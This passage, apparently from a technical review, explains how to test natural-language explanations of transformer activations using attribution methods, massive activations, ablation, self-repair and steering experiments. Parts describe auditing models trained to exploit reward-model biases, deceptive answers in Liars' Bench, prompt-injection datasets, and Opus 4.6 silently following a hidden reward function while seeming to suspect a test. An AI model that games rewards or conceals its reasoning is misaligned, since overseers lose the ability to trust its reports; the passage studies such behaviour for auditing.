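Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace the credit with a method called UNPACK, which needs one forward pass and no training. They treat both heads and MLPs as lookups that weight a set of values by how well their keys match. For a head, the values come from the source tokens. For an MLP, they are the neurons' output vectors, which are fixed, so all the upstream credit goes to whatever activated the neurons. With the normalization held constant, a neuron's input is a dot product of its key $k_j$ with a sum of earlier contributions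 $\tilde c$, and contribution $c$ gets the share

$$I_{j \to c} = I_j \, \frac{k_j \cdot \tilde c}{\sum_{c'} k_j \cdot \tilde c'}$$

where $I_j$ is the neuron's own credit. Take the neuron that contributed 1.0 toward "rabbit", and suppose its input is 4, of which the "carrot" head supplied 3 and the rhyme head 1. The heads then get indirect credits of 0.75 and 0.25. The procedure can continue backward from each head until it reaches the embeddings. Chen and colleagues start from an output token or a component, but a claim's direction would work in the same way.

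The formula becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. Inputs of 10 and −9 sum to 1, so their shares would be 10 and −9 times the neuron's credit. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues keep the size of the denominator from falling below 0.8 times the sum of the inputs' absolute values. That minimum is 15.2 here, which reduces the shares to about 0.66 and −0.59 times the credit. The shares then no longer add up to the neuron's credit.

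UNPACK's formulas fit the ungated MLPs of GPT-2 and Pythia, the models Chen and colleagues tested it on. The rules that Arora and colleagues use fit the gated MLPs of Qwen and Llama better. These rules hold the attention weights, the normalization scale and the curved part of the gate constant, and halve the credit wherever two quantities are multiplied. For example, if a neuron multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input assigns 6 to each factor, a total of 12. Halving assigns 3 to each, which adds up to the actual 6.

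A transcoder takes a different route by replacing the MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train a wider MLP to imitate the original's output while keeping few features active. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. The credit that an active feature $i'$ in a later layer passes directly to feature $i$ is

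$$z_i \,\big(f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\,i'}\big)$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier feature's activation. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so it describes a connection that holds for every text. To pass credit through a head, one splits the head's score by source token as before, with $f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\,i'}$ in place of $u$.

To check a claim, one would start with the features that have the largest $z_i\,(u \cdot f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\,i})$ and trace each back in this way.

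Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by all the token embeddings shows which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one GPT-2 feature, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. The open tool *circuit-tracer* computes direct effects between features for models that already have transcoders.

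However, a transcoder only approximates the MLP, so one should first compute the claim score of the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's output. If this error is as large as the claim score of the MLP's output, the trace can't explain that score. Even an accurate transcoder may compute the right output differently from the MLP, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that multi-step effects in their graphs may not exist in the original model.

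In all of these methods, credit isn't the same as causal effect. Chen and colleagues applied UNPACK to a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Some components in the first layer received high credit whether or not a name was repeated. But among the heads that earlier experiments had shown to matter, those in layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) appeared in the traced sources 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated.

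Before concluding that attention heads contributed nothing to "rabbit", one should trace the MLP's strongest neurons back to those heads, then repeat the trace on a similar couplet with a different rhyme. Heads whose indirect credit drops sharply in the second trace are good candidates for ablation.

### When a later component erases the claim

A negative MLP contribution looks like evidence against a claim, but the MLP may be removing information that the model has already used. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured this kind of erasure in a four-layer model with the projection ratio

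$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is the proportion of a written vector $b$ that is present in a later vector $a$. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer were writing the opposite of its output. When Janiak and colleagues removed that output from what these heads read, leaving the rest of the model alone, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to the earlier one.

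Heads did the erasing in this experiment, and there is less direct evidence that MLPs do it. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose weights would suit them to erasing. Oskin found that the bottom two layers of a 12-layer model erase the input token from its original direction and store the information in a different one, but this result is for whole layers, not MLPs alone. Geva and colleagues give some evidence against MLPs erasing. When a word lost its place as the top candidate, the ten largest neuron contributions in that MLP had an average effect on it close to zero; other words had overtaken it. MLPs pushed leading candidates down strongly only in the last few layers.

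Negative contributions are common. Oskin found that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token typically added up to seven times the net support for it, so one negative term is not a reason to reject a claim. The total in the activation matters first, because that is what the AV receives.

If the total is low, the running score can show whether it was higher earlier. For example, if "rabbit" scores 4 after layer 10 and 0.5 after layer 21, and the MLP in layer 20 contributed −3.5, the model seems to have represented the word and then removed it. To test this, one can subtract the earlier "rabbit" contributions from that MLP's input and recompute its output. If the −3.5 shrinks to almost nothing, the MLP was erasing those contributions. If it stays the same, the MLP would have subtracted "rabbit" anyway, and its score relative to its average output will probably be near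 zero.

A drop in the score can also mean that the information has moved to another direction, as with the input token in Oskin's model. One should train a probe for the same claim on activations from the verbalized layer itself before calling the explanation wrong. If that probe also fails to detect the information, the explanation is wrong about this activation, even if it would have been right about an earlier one.

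## Individual residual dimensions: what single coordinates can and cannot confirm

Besides splitting an activation by component, one can look at its individual coordinates, called residual dimensions. They take no extra work to obtain, but single coordinates rarely have meanings that would make a claim easy to check, such as coordinate 1,415 being large exactly when the model represents a rabbit. A few coordinates do have a fixed role in how the model works, and these can distort the other comparisons.

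### Why a concept has no coordinate of its own

Suppose we rotate every vector in the residual stream with a matrix $R$. If we also multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it by $R^{\top}$, every component still receives the same input:

$$(W R^{\top})(R h) = W h$$

If we rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model computes the same function, as the forum post *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* points out. This also holds with RMS normalization, because a rotation preserves length and we can first move the learned constants into the next matrix. Claim scores stay the same if we rotate the claims' directions too, since $(Ru) \cdot (Rh) = u \cdot h$. But the coordinates of $h$ change, so the architecture gives us no reason to expect "rabbit" to lie along one coordinate instead of a mixture of thousands.

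In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a direction that spreads evenly over all of them has entries of size 1/64, so moving three units toward "rabbit" shifts each coordinate by only about 0.05. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured a coordinate of median size in Meta's LLaMA2-7B and found an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 across texts. A shift of 0.05 is too small to spot against that variation. The dot product with the whole direction combines all 4,096 shifts into a shift of three. If the coordinates vary independently with that standard deviation, the dot product also has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the shift is ten times as large.

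Real models don't fit the rotation argument perfectly, however. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates differ statistically from random directions, a property called a privileged basis. They ruled out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam scales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's own gradient, so the choice of coordinates affects what the model learns. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. A model trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis, though the replication used a model of only 12 million parameters.

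A privileged basis only means that the coordinates are statistically unusual. It doesn't give them meanings that one could compare with a sentence.

### Massive activations

The most unusual coordinates hold what Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations, using "activation" to mean a single number, not a whole vector. They count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, such values occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Across 100 texts, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, so they barely depend on what the text is about.

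Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced where these values come from. One or two early sublayers write them, they persist through the middle of the model, and late sublayers cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the main source is an early MLP, whose output in an affected coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalized input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant and $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share. When an input aligns with $s$, these coordinates all become large together, in nearly fixed proportions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the tokens where this happens spike tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.4% of vocabulary items become spike tokens in first position, so the word itself hardly matters.

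A single coordinate can even control whether massive activations appear. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that these activations appear when one coordinate of the MLP's input is large enough (or, in some models, small enough). That coordinate's position is fixed for a given model. The coordinate is important, but it controls a constant pattern rather than a topic.

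These values are present at the layer where the Qwen NLA reads its activations. The MLPs of Qwen's fourth and fifth layers introduce them, and only the last two layers, after the NLA's layer, remove them. One or two early MLPs can therefore account for most of the activation's length at a spike token, whatever the explanation is about. This could affect the couplet, because its newline is the first in the prompt. One should check whether that newline is a spike token in the model under study before comparing components there.

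Gemma 3 needs particular care because its activations can be too large for the float16 number format. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes values above 65,536, the format's limit, which turn into infinities when software stores them as float16. It attributes the problem to Gemma's extra normalization after each sublayer, which produced excessively large outputs. In models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, however, such a step reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520.

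### How they distort length and similarity

Take the two average values from LLaMA2-7B, and suppose the other 4,094 coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 1. The two large coordinates together have length 2,968, while all the others have length 64. Now take a second spike token with the same two large values and completely unrelated values everywhere else. The cosine similarity of the two activations is

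$$\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{2557^2 + 1507^2 + 4094} \approx 0.9995$$

By this measure they look identical, although 4,094 of their 4,096 coordinates are unrelated. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured similarities approaching 1.0 between spike tokens that had been quite different from one another before the early MLP ran.

An NLA has the same difficulty. After rescaling to length 1, the squared distance between the two example activations is only about 0.0009. An AR that has learned the usual spike pattern therefore barely reduces its error by reproducing the rest. In the vector the AV receives, everything except the spike makes up 2% of the length.

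Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly counteracted this when they began rewarding the AV according to the logarithm of the error. They made the change for a different reason, which was that they had found rare activations of extreme length in Gemma 3 27B, and they note that the logarithm no longer served that purpose once they rescaled every activation. Halving a tiny error still counts as much as halving a large one, so the AV has some incentive to describe details at spike tokens. But it can benefit only from details the AR has learned to use.

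A single large coordinate can also distort a claim score. If a probe's direction has an entry of 0.01 in the coordinate that holds 2,557, that coordinate adds about 26 to the score, far more than the three units for "rabbit".

### What subtracting the average does

The effect of subtracting an average from values that hardly vary depends on which tokens the average includes. Suppose one token in 100 is a spike token and the two coordinates are near zero elsewhere. Their averages over all tokens are then about 26 and −15. Subtracting these averages leaves a spike token almost unchanged, with 2,531 in the first coordinate, but puts about −26 and 15 into every ordinary activation. Two ordinary activations with nothing in common would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.18 because of the subtraction alone.

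Averaging over spike tokens alone works better because it removes the constant part, reducing the probe's error from 26 to about 1.4 at a typical spike token. But the two coordinates still have standard deviations of 141 and 83, which together exceed the length of 64 in all the other coordinates. Comparisons of length or similarity should therefore also leave these two coordinates out or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Leaving them out probably loses little, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found that fixing the massive values at their averages hardly affected LLaMA2-7B's performance, although setting them to zero ruined it.

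A massive value in one coordinate can support a claim about the token's role, such as that it is the first token or ends a sentence, though it is easier to check this by looking at the text. The value can't support a claim about subject matter, for example rabbits, and its absence isn't evidence against one.

### SAE features as an alternative

The features of a sparse autoencoder are better units for comparing with words, because the SAE learns them from data instead of taking the coordinates as they come. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives the reason for not using single units, which often respond to several unrelated things. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the SAE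 approximates coordinate $k$ of the activation as

$$h_k \approx b_k + \sum_i f_i\, d_{i,k}$$

where $b_k$ is a constant. The coordinate mixes every active feature whose direction has an entry there, so very different sets of features can produce the same value.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether SAE features supported their NLAs' explanations and found generally strong agreement. They add that the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the explanations often make claims more specific than the broad concepts that features capture. For example, a feature for Korean history would support both a true claim that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty and a false claim that it names a particular chronicle. The strong agreement is therefore compatible with the low share of correct details in the same NLA's explanations.

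A missing feature is weak evidence against a claim. In one of their audits, they studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The SAE had features for single biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's explanations mentioned that idea, which was part of the model's training. However, the NLA had started as a copy of this model, so the AV could have inherited information about the biases rather than decoded it from the activation.

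Researchers have also given feature directions to verbalizers. Neuronpedia (2026) reports from an informal test that the AV for Gemma 3 27B sometimes describes a feature much as the feature's strongest example texts suggest. *Explaining sae features with foreign natural language* maps 45 features of Qwen2.5-7B into Gemma's activation space. Gemma's AV described these features much more like the Qwen AV did than it described random directions. This makes it less likely that the descriptions are a quirk of one verbalizer, but the two AVs could still share errors because they learned by the same method.

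### A test on 4.7 million explanations

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether measurements at a token predict its explanation, in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. Explaining every token takes a lot of compute, so they wanted to know which tokens an auditor should choose to explain. They ran the four released NLAs on every token of their transcripts, which produced 4,705,657 explanations.

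The transcripts came from four datasets. OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust contain attacks that try to make a model follow inserted instructions. Liars' Bench contains honest and deceptive answers, and covers only the two largest models. The fourth dataset comes from "taboo" models, which are the four target models trained further to hint at a secret word without saying it. This gives 14 pairs of dataset and model.

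DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged each explanation by itself, using one question per dataset. For Liars' Bench, the question was whether the explanation indicates that the model is being deceptive or concealing something. Explanations that got a yes count as on-task. They made up 1% to 2% of explanations in Liars' Bench and 68% to 86% in Tensor Trust.

Torrielli and colleagues then tested thirteen signals, all available before anyone writes an explanation. Four concern the next-token prediction, such as how uncertain it is. Four concern attention patterns and five the activation itself. Two of the activation signals measure how far a few coordinates dominate:

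$$\text{peak ratio} = \frac{\max_k |h_k|}{\lVert h \rVert / \sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{dominant share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} h_k^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $S$ contains those whose median size is more than ten times that of coordinates in general. $S$ may include both coordinates with massive activations, which are large at only a few tokens, and "outlier features", which are coordinates that are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues distinguish the two and found no overlap between them in LLaMA2-7B.

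The other activation signals are the activation's length compared with the transcript's median, the change from the previous token at the last layer, and the same change at the NLA's layer with $S$ left out. Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen on-task token ranks above a randomly chosen off-task one (0.5 is chance). If low values of a signal pick out on-task tokens, the ranking in the table is reversed.

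| Dataset | Model | Strongest signal | On-task tokens have | AUROC | Chat structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | Qwen2.5-7B | Peak ratio | Lower values | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | Change without $S$ | Higher values | 0.685 | 0.759 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | Change without $S$ | Higher values | 0.635 | 0.774 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Attention away from first tokens | Higher values | 0.673 | 0.819 |
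| Tensor Trust | Qwen2.5-7B | Change at last layer | Higher values | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | Length | Higher values | 0.719 | 0.709 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | Change without $S$ | Higher values | 0.672 | 0.658 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Change without $S$ | Higher values | 0.695 | 0.738 |
| Liars' Bench | Gemma 3 27B | Disagreement among heads | Lower values | 0.717 | 0.915 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Disagreement among heads | Lower values | 0.682 | 0.943 |
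| Taboo models | Qwen2.5-7B | Dominant share | Higher values | 0.796 | 0.850 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | Dominant share | Higher values | 0.681 | 0.850 |
| | Gemma 3 27B | Dominant share | Higher values | 0.651 | 0.831 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | Change without $S$ | Higher values | 0.723 | 0.904 |

An activation signal was strongest in 11 of the 14 pairs and an attention signal in the other three. The best result for any signal, 0.796, came from the dominant share. A few coordinates that carry little information about content can therefore help predict what an explanation will be about.

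But the prediction doesn't transfer between tasks. For the same Qwen model, on-task tokens had a higher dominant share in the taboo transcripts and a lower one in OpenPromptInjection, where the unreversed AUROC was 0.261. Eight of the thirteen signals reversed their usual direction in at least five pairs. Without labelled examples from the task, nobody could tell whether a high value counts for or against an on-task explanation.

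The dominant share also fails as a signal at its highest values. On-task tokens tend to have a higher dominant share than others, but on the Qwen and Gemma taboo models, the token with the highest share was a spike token in every transcript, and its explanation was never on-task. The spikes leave little of these tokens' activations for other information. The first token's case is simpler, since it has no earlier text to carry information about. Combining the dominant share with another signal raised the rate of on-task top choices from zero to about 60% for Qwen and Gemma 3 27B, but only to 1% for Gemma 3 12B.

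### A baseline that never runs the model

The table's last column is from a simple classifier that uses only a token's position and its place in the chat, for example whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message or the reply. It beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 pairs. On three datasets, an auditor who explained only the 5% of tokens chosen by the classifier would find at least one on-task explanation in at least 95.8% as many transcripts as by explaining every token. On Liars' Bench, the figure was 81.3%.

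When Torrielli and colleagues compared only tokens with similar positions and roles, the average AUROC of the dominant share hardly changed, from 0.647 to 0.651, so the activation signals are not mere substitutes for position. Still, a measurement can agree with an explanation simply because both depend on where the token is in the chat, so that possibility is worth checking first.

Before the main experiment, Torrielli and colleagues chose disagreement among attention heads as their primary signal for Liars' Bench and Tensor Trust because it did best in a pilot. It was the strongest signal on Liars' Bench, but within single transcripts its AUROC for Gemma 3 27B dropped from 0.717 to 0.510, close to chance. The signal had mostly been separating one chat role from another. Attention signals also correlated much more strongly with position than activation signals did (0.69 versus 0.17 on average).

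Attention measures did better when combined. On OpenPromptInjection, Torrielli and colleagues combined the share of attention on the supplied context with the attention that had moved away from the first four tokens. The combination had an AUROC of 0.81 for both Gemma models, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for chat structure.

### Relevance is not truth

All these scores measure whether an explanation is relevant to the audit. The judge never saw the transcript, so it would count an explanation that wrongly accused an honest model of lying as on-task. The label is especially loose in Tensor Trust, where prompts tell the model to protect an access code. An explanation of a model obeying that instruction can satisfy the judge's question even when there is no attack.

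The taboo models come closest to a test of truth, because the secret word is known. The explanations contained it at 14% to 27% of tokens, even though the verbalizers weren't trained on these models. Torrielli and colleagues also compared tokens where models with different secrets had processed the same text. In these cases, the explanations contained the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text can't account for this difference, so the word must have come from the activations. This supports the explanations as a whole, but it doesn't show that any of the thirteen signals can distinguish a true claim from a false one.

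The signals also don't measure the vectors that attention heads add or the outputs of MLPs. For heads, they use only attention patterns, which show where each head attends. Torrielli and colleagues list further limits, including a single judge model, one layer per target model and fairly short transcripts. Their explanations and code are public, so a natural next test would be to score each head's and MLP's contribution toward the secret word at every token and check whether the scores predict which tokens' explanations contain the word.

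## Testing a link by changing the activation

A component can have a high claim score even if the explanation doesn't depend on it. For example, head A may point toward "rabbit" at the couplet's newline while the AV writes "rabbit" because of something an MLP added. Testing for dependence requires changing the activation and checking whether the explanation changes. Nobody seems to have published this test for an NLA, though researchers have used parts of it elsewhere.

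### The test in order

The first step, before ablating anything, is to choose the claim to test and decide which wordings count as making it. This is necessary because explanations of the same activation differ from sample to sample. If an explanation makes 20 claims and each one appears in half of all samples, about ten will be missing from the next sample even if the activation is unchanged. Someone who ablates a head first and then looks for missing claims will therefore find some even if the ablation had no effect. It also helps to choose the claim from one batch of explanations and measure its frequency in a fresh batch, because a claim chosen for being frequent will tend to be less frequent in the second batch.

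The frequency is the share of sampled explanations that make the claim. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses this measure with four samples per vector and whole-word matching, so "dancer" doesn't count as "dance". It also reports how often at least one of the four explanations contains the word, but that figure shows changes poorly. If ablation halves a claim's frequency from 60% to 30%, the chance of seeing it at least once in four samples only falls from 97% to 76%. Four samples are also too few to estimate the frequency precisely. With 50 samples, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 10 points.

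The next step is to remove the component's contribution, verbalize the new activation and count how many explanations still make the claim. Almost any change to the vector could make some claims rarer, so the test also needs controls that remove the contributions of randomly chosen components, rescaled to the same length as the tested one. If the tested component were no different from 20 such controls, it would produce the largest drop about once in 21 tries. With the original activation, the test covers 22 activations, which takes 550,000 tokens at 50 explanations per activation and 500 tokens per explanation.

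Real contributions are probably better controls than random directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost everything the AV has learned to respond to, so subtracting it may have very little effect, and any real component could look important by comparison.

Controls should match the removed contribution's angle to the activation as well as its length, because the AV receives the activation rescaled to a fixed length. Removing a contribution of length 10 from an activation of length 50 turns the activation by about 11 degrees if the two are perpendicular, but not at all if they point the same way.

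The rescaling can also make a claim more frequent, even when the subtracted component is unrelated to it. In the invented example with four coordinates, the activation scores 2.9 for "rabbit" and has length 10.5, or 0.28 per unit of length. Subtracting the embedding, which scores zero, leaves the score at 2.9 but reduces the length to 3.1, so the score per unit of length rises to 0.94. The AV might then mention rabbits more often.

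### Subtracting a contribution or ablating the component

One way to remove a component is to subtract its contribution from the finished activation, which gives $h - a_j$. The other is to replace its output with some $\tilde a_j$ while the model is running, and let everything after it compute again:

$$h_{\mathrm{abl}} = h - (a_j - \tilde a_j) + \sum_{k \text{ after } j} (a_k' - a_k)$$

Here $a_k'$ is what component $k$ contributes in the altered run. The sum on the right is the response of the later components, which subtraction leaves out. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) makes the same distinction for a model's output and calls the two quantities the direct effect and the total effect. In the earlier example of the layer 8 head and the layer 12 MLP, subtracting the head's contribution removes 1 unit of "rabbit", while ablating the head removes all 5.

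Subtraction tests whether the AV needs this particular vector to make the claim, while ablation tests whether the target model needs the component to build an activation that leads to the claim. For the last MLP before the AV's layer, the two tests are the same (with $\tilde a_j$ set to zero) because no other component runs between that MLP and the activation the AV reads. For a head in layer 3, they could give very different results.

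The effect of an ablation also depends on which tokens it covers. The sum for the newline contains only what components added at the newline, so the matching ablation changes the head's output only there. If the head had already helped to work out the rhyme at "it", the result is still stored at that token, where other heads can read it. Ablating the head at every token would remove this earlier contribution too, but the effect would no longer correspond to one term of the sum.

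An intermediate option is to remove a contribution only from the inputs of selected later components. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares this with full ablation for retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text. The selected backup heads increased their contribution on average after full ablation, but their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly after the narrower removal. The backup heads were apparently responding to more than the missing vector in their own input, so the narrower removal can't substitute for full ablation.

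### Self-repair

Ablating a component can understate how much it matters, because later components can compensate. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention layer that promoted the answer, a later attention layer promoted it more strongly. They call this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit.

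Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a head that had directly raised the correct token's logit made that logit higher.

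The same calculation works with a claim score in place of the logit:

$$\text{repair} = u \cdot (h_{\mathrm{abl}} - h) + u \cdot (a_j - \tilde a_j) = \sum_{k \text{ after } j} u \cdot (a_k' - a_k)$$

This takes one extra run of the target model per component and requires no explanations, so it is worth doing before the compute-heavy sampling. If the value is large and positive, an unchanged explanation doesn't show that the component is irrelevant.

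Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms behind this repair. First, removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left. They roughly estimate that this accounts for possibly 30% of the repair. Second, later neurons that were erasing part of the head's output stop doing so once the head is gone. If a neuron was cancelling 70% of what the head writes, ablating the head removes only the remaining 30%.

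Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the units that seem to "repair" a model after damage are already working in the normal run. They studied neurons that carry a model's judgment of whether a statement is true, and changed their activation in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement. The contributions of later units changed almost linearly, whereas units that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of 81 later units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights, which oppose the signal and do so less as it weakens. The units came from a list chosen for their true-or-false vocabulary, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

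Their stepwise method would also improve the test of an explanation. Instead of deleting head A's output, one can blend it with the head's output on a matched couplet that has a different rhyme:

$$\tilde a_j = (1-k)\,a_j(x) + k\,a_j(x')$$

As $k$ increases from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, a claim that depends on the head should appear less and less often. A steady decline is much less likely to occur by chance than a single drop.

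It isn't clear how much self-repair happens early enough to affect an explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found are in layers 22 and 24, and the counterweight they highlight is in layer 27. The NLA reads layer 20, so the effects of these components don't reach the AV. However, Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier studies measured repair through the output vocabulary, which works less well far from the last layer, so they could have missed repair in earlier layers.

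When several heads do the same job, ablating one may change nothing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads from a small model one after another, and the net backup response grew as more were removed. It would make sense to ablate the highest-scoring heads together and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size.

### Vectors that the AV has never received

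Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create internal states that no input would produce. The AV was trained only on natural activations, so it may drop "rabbit" just because the ablated vector is unlike its training data. Setting an output to zero is the riskiest choice, since Rushing and Nanda found that it changes the length of the residual stream most. At a spike token, zeroing the early MLP that writes the massive activations would remove most of the vector. Replacing the output with the component's average, or with its output on other prompts, is safer. McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation because single replacements gave noisy results.

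*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* defines "activation shift" as the squared distance between two rescaled activations, divided by the usual variance among activations. A value of 1 means the change is about as large as the normal spread between neutral prompts. The paper used this measure to compare models before and after further training, but it could be used just as well to measure how far an ablation has moved the activation.

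One can also pass the ablated activation through the AV and the AR and see whether the reconstruction is much worse than usual. Reconstruction can be poor even for natural activations. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) reports an NLA for Qwen3-1.7B that reached an FVE of 0.632 on web and chat text but only 0.304 on the model's own reasoning about maths problems. It takes less compute to check whether the explanation has lost unrelated claims. If it stops mentioning verse and a playful tone as well as "rabbit", the ablation has probably done general damage.

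### Whether the model's behaviour changes

The test so far still relies on the AV whose claim is in doubt. The standard in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is a check that doesn't depend on the explanation, such as swapping Texas features for California ones in the Dallas prompt. The second half of the test therefore measures what the target model does. If the claim is that the couplet will end in "rabbit", one ablates the same component, samples many continuations, and counts how often the couplet ends in "rabbit". The random controls are the same as before.

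The claim has to predict a particular change in the output. Damage to a model can ruin a line of verse in many ways, so a garbled ending shouldn't count as support. A claim such as "playful verse" is too vague for this test to provide much evidence for or against it.

Changing the activation can also alter the explanation without altering the behaviour. If the claim disappears but the couplet still ends in "rabbit", later layers may have compensated for the change, or the model may never have used the information behind the AV's claim.

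Without an intervention, a match between explanations and behaviour is only a correlation. Vitenko compared explanations at different paragraph breaks in 289 correct solutions. The word "Wait" appeared in 43.6% of explanations just before a paragraph that began with "Wait", and in 1.7% of those before a paragraph with no such sign of doubt. The AV evidently picks up something that correlates with the coming doubt but does not necessarily cause it.

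### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a causal link by working in the other direction, from an edited explanation to the activation. For the couplet, they took the difference $\Delta$ between the AR's outputs for the mouse and rabbit versions of the newline's explanation. They then added it to Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the newline, in the layer that the NLA reads:

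$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ is the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At strengths of 0.5 and above, no completion ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house", about equally often, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Fewer than 80% of the completions ended in either word, and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

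They also tried direct patching, which replaces the activation with the one the AR reconstructs from the edited explanation, scaled to the original activation's length. This didn't change Opus 4.6's behaviour. It consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", provided that the NLA was for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter most at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be reconstructed imperfectly.

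The layer could matter because, when the model writes the second line, its heads read the newline at every layer. Heads at layers up to the patched one still read the newline's original vectors. If they have already read "rabbit" from those vectors, the patch comes too late.

The Haiku result is the strongest of these. Steering adds a vector at whatever strength the researcher chooses, so "mouse" may outweigh a "rabbit" that the model gets from elsewhere. Patching keeps the activation's length but replaces everything else with what the AR can rebuild from the edited text, and in Haiku that was enough to produce the new rhyme.

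A steering vector can also produce the intended effect without resembling anything the model does naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied a task in which the model tracks a state in a known 16-dimensional subspace. A standard steering vector produced the intended next state in 64.3% of held-out cases. But it was 2.19 times as large as the matching edit within the subspace, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay inside the subspace. The rabbit edit may have worked in a similarly unnatural way.

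### Editing "reward" to "penalty"

In the couplet, the edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might just make that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this problem in a second experiment. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contains a reward function that rewards only even numbers. Opus always gives an odd number without the function and almost always gives an even one with it, but never mentions the reward. The explanations do mention it, and also suggest that Opus suspects a test and is considering both kinds of answer.

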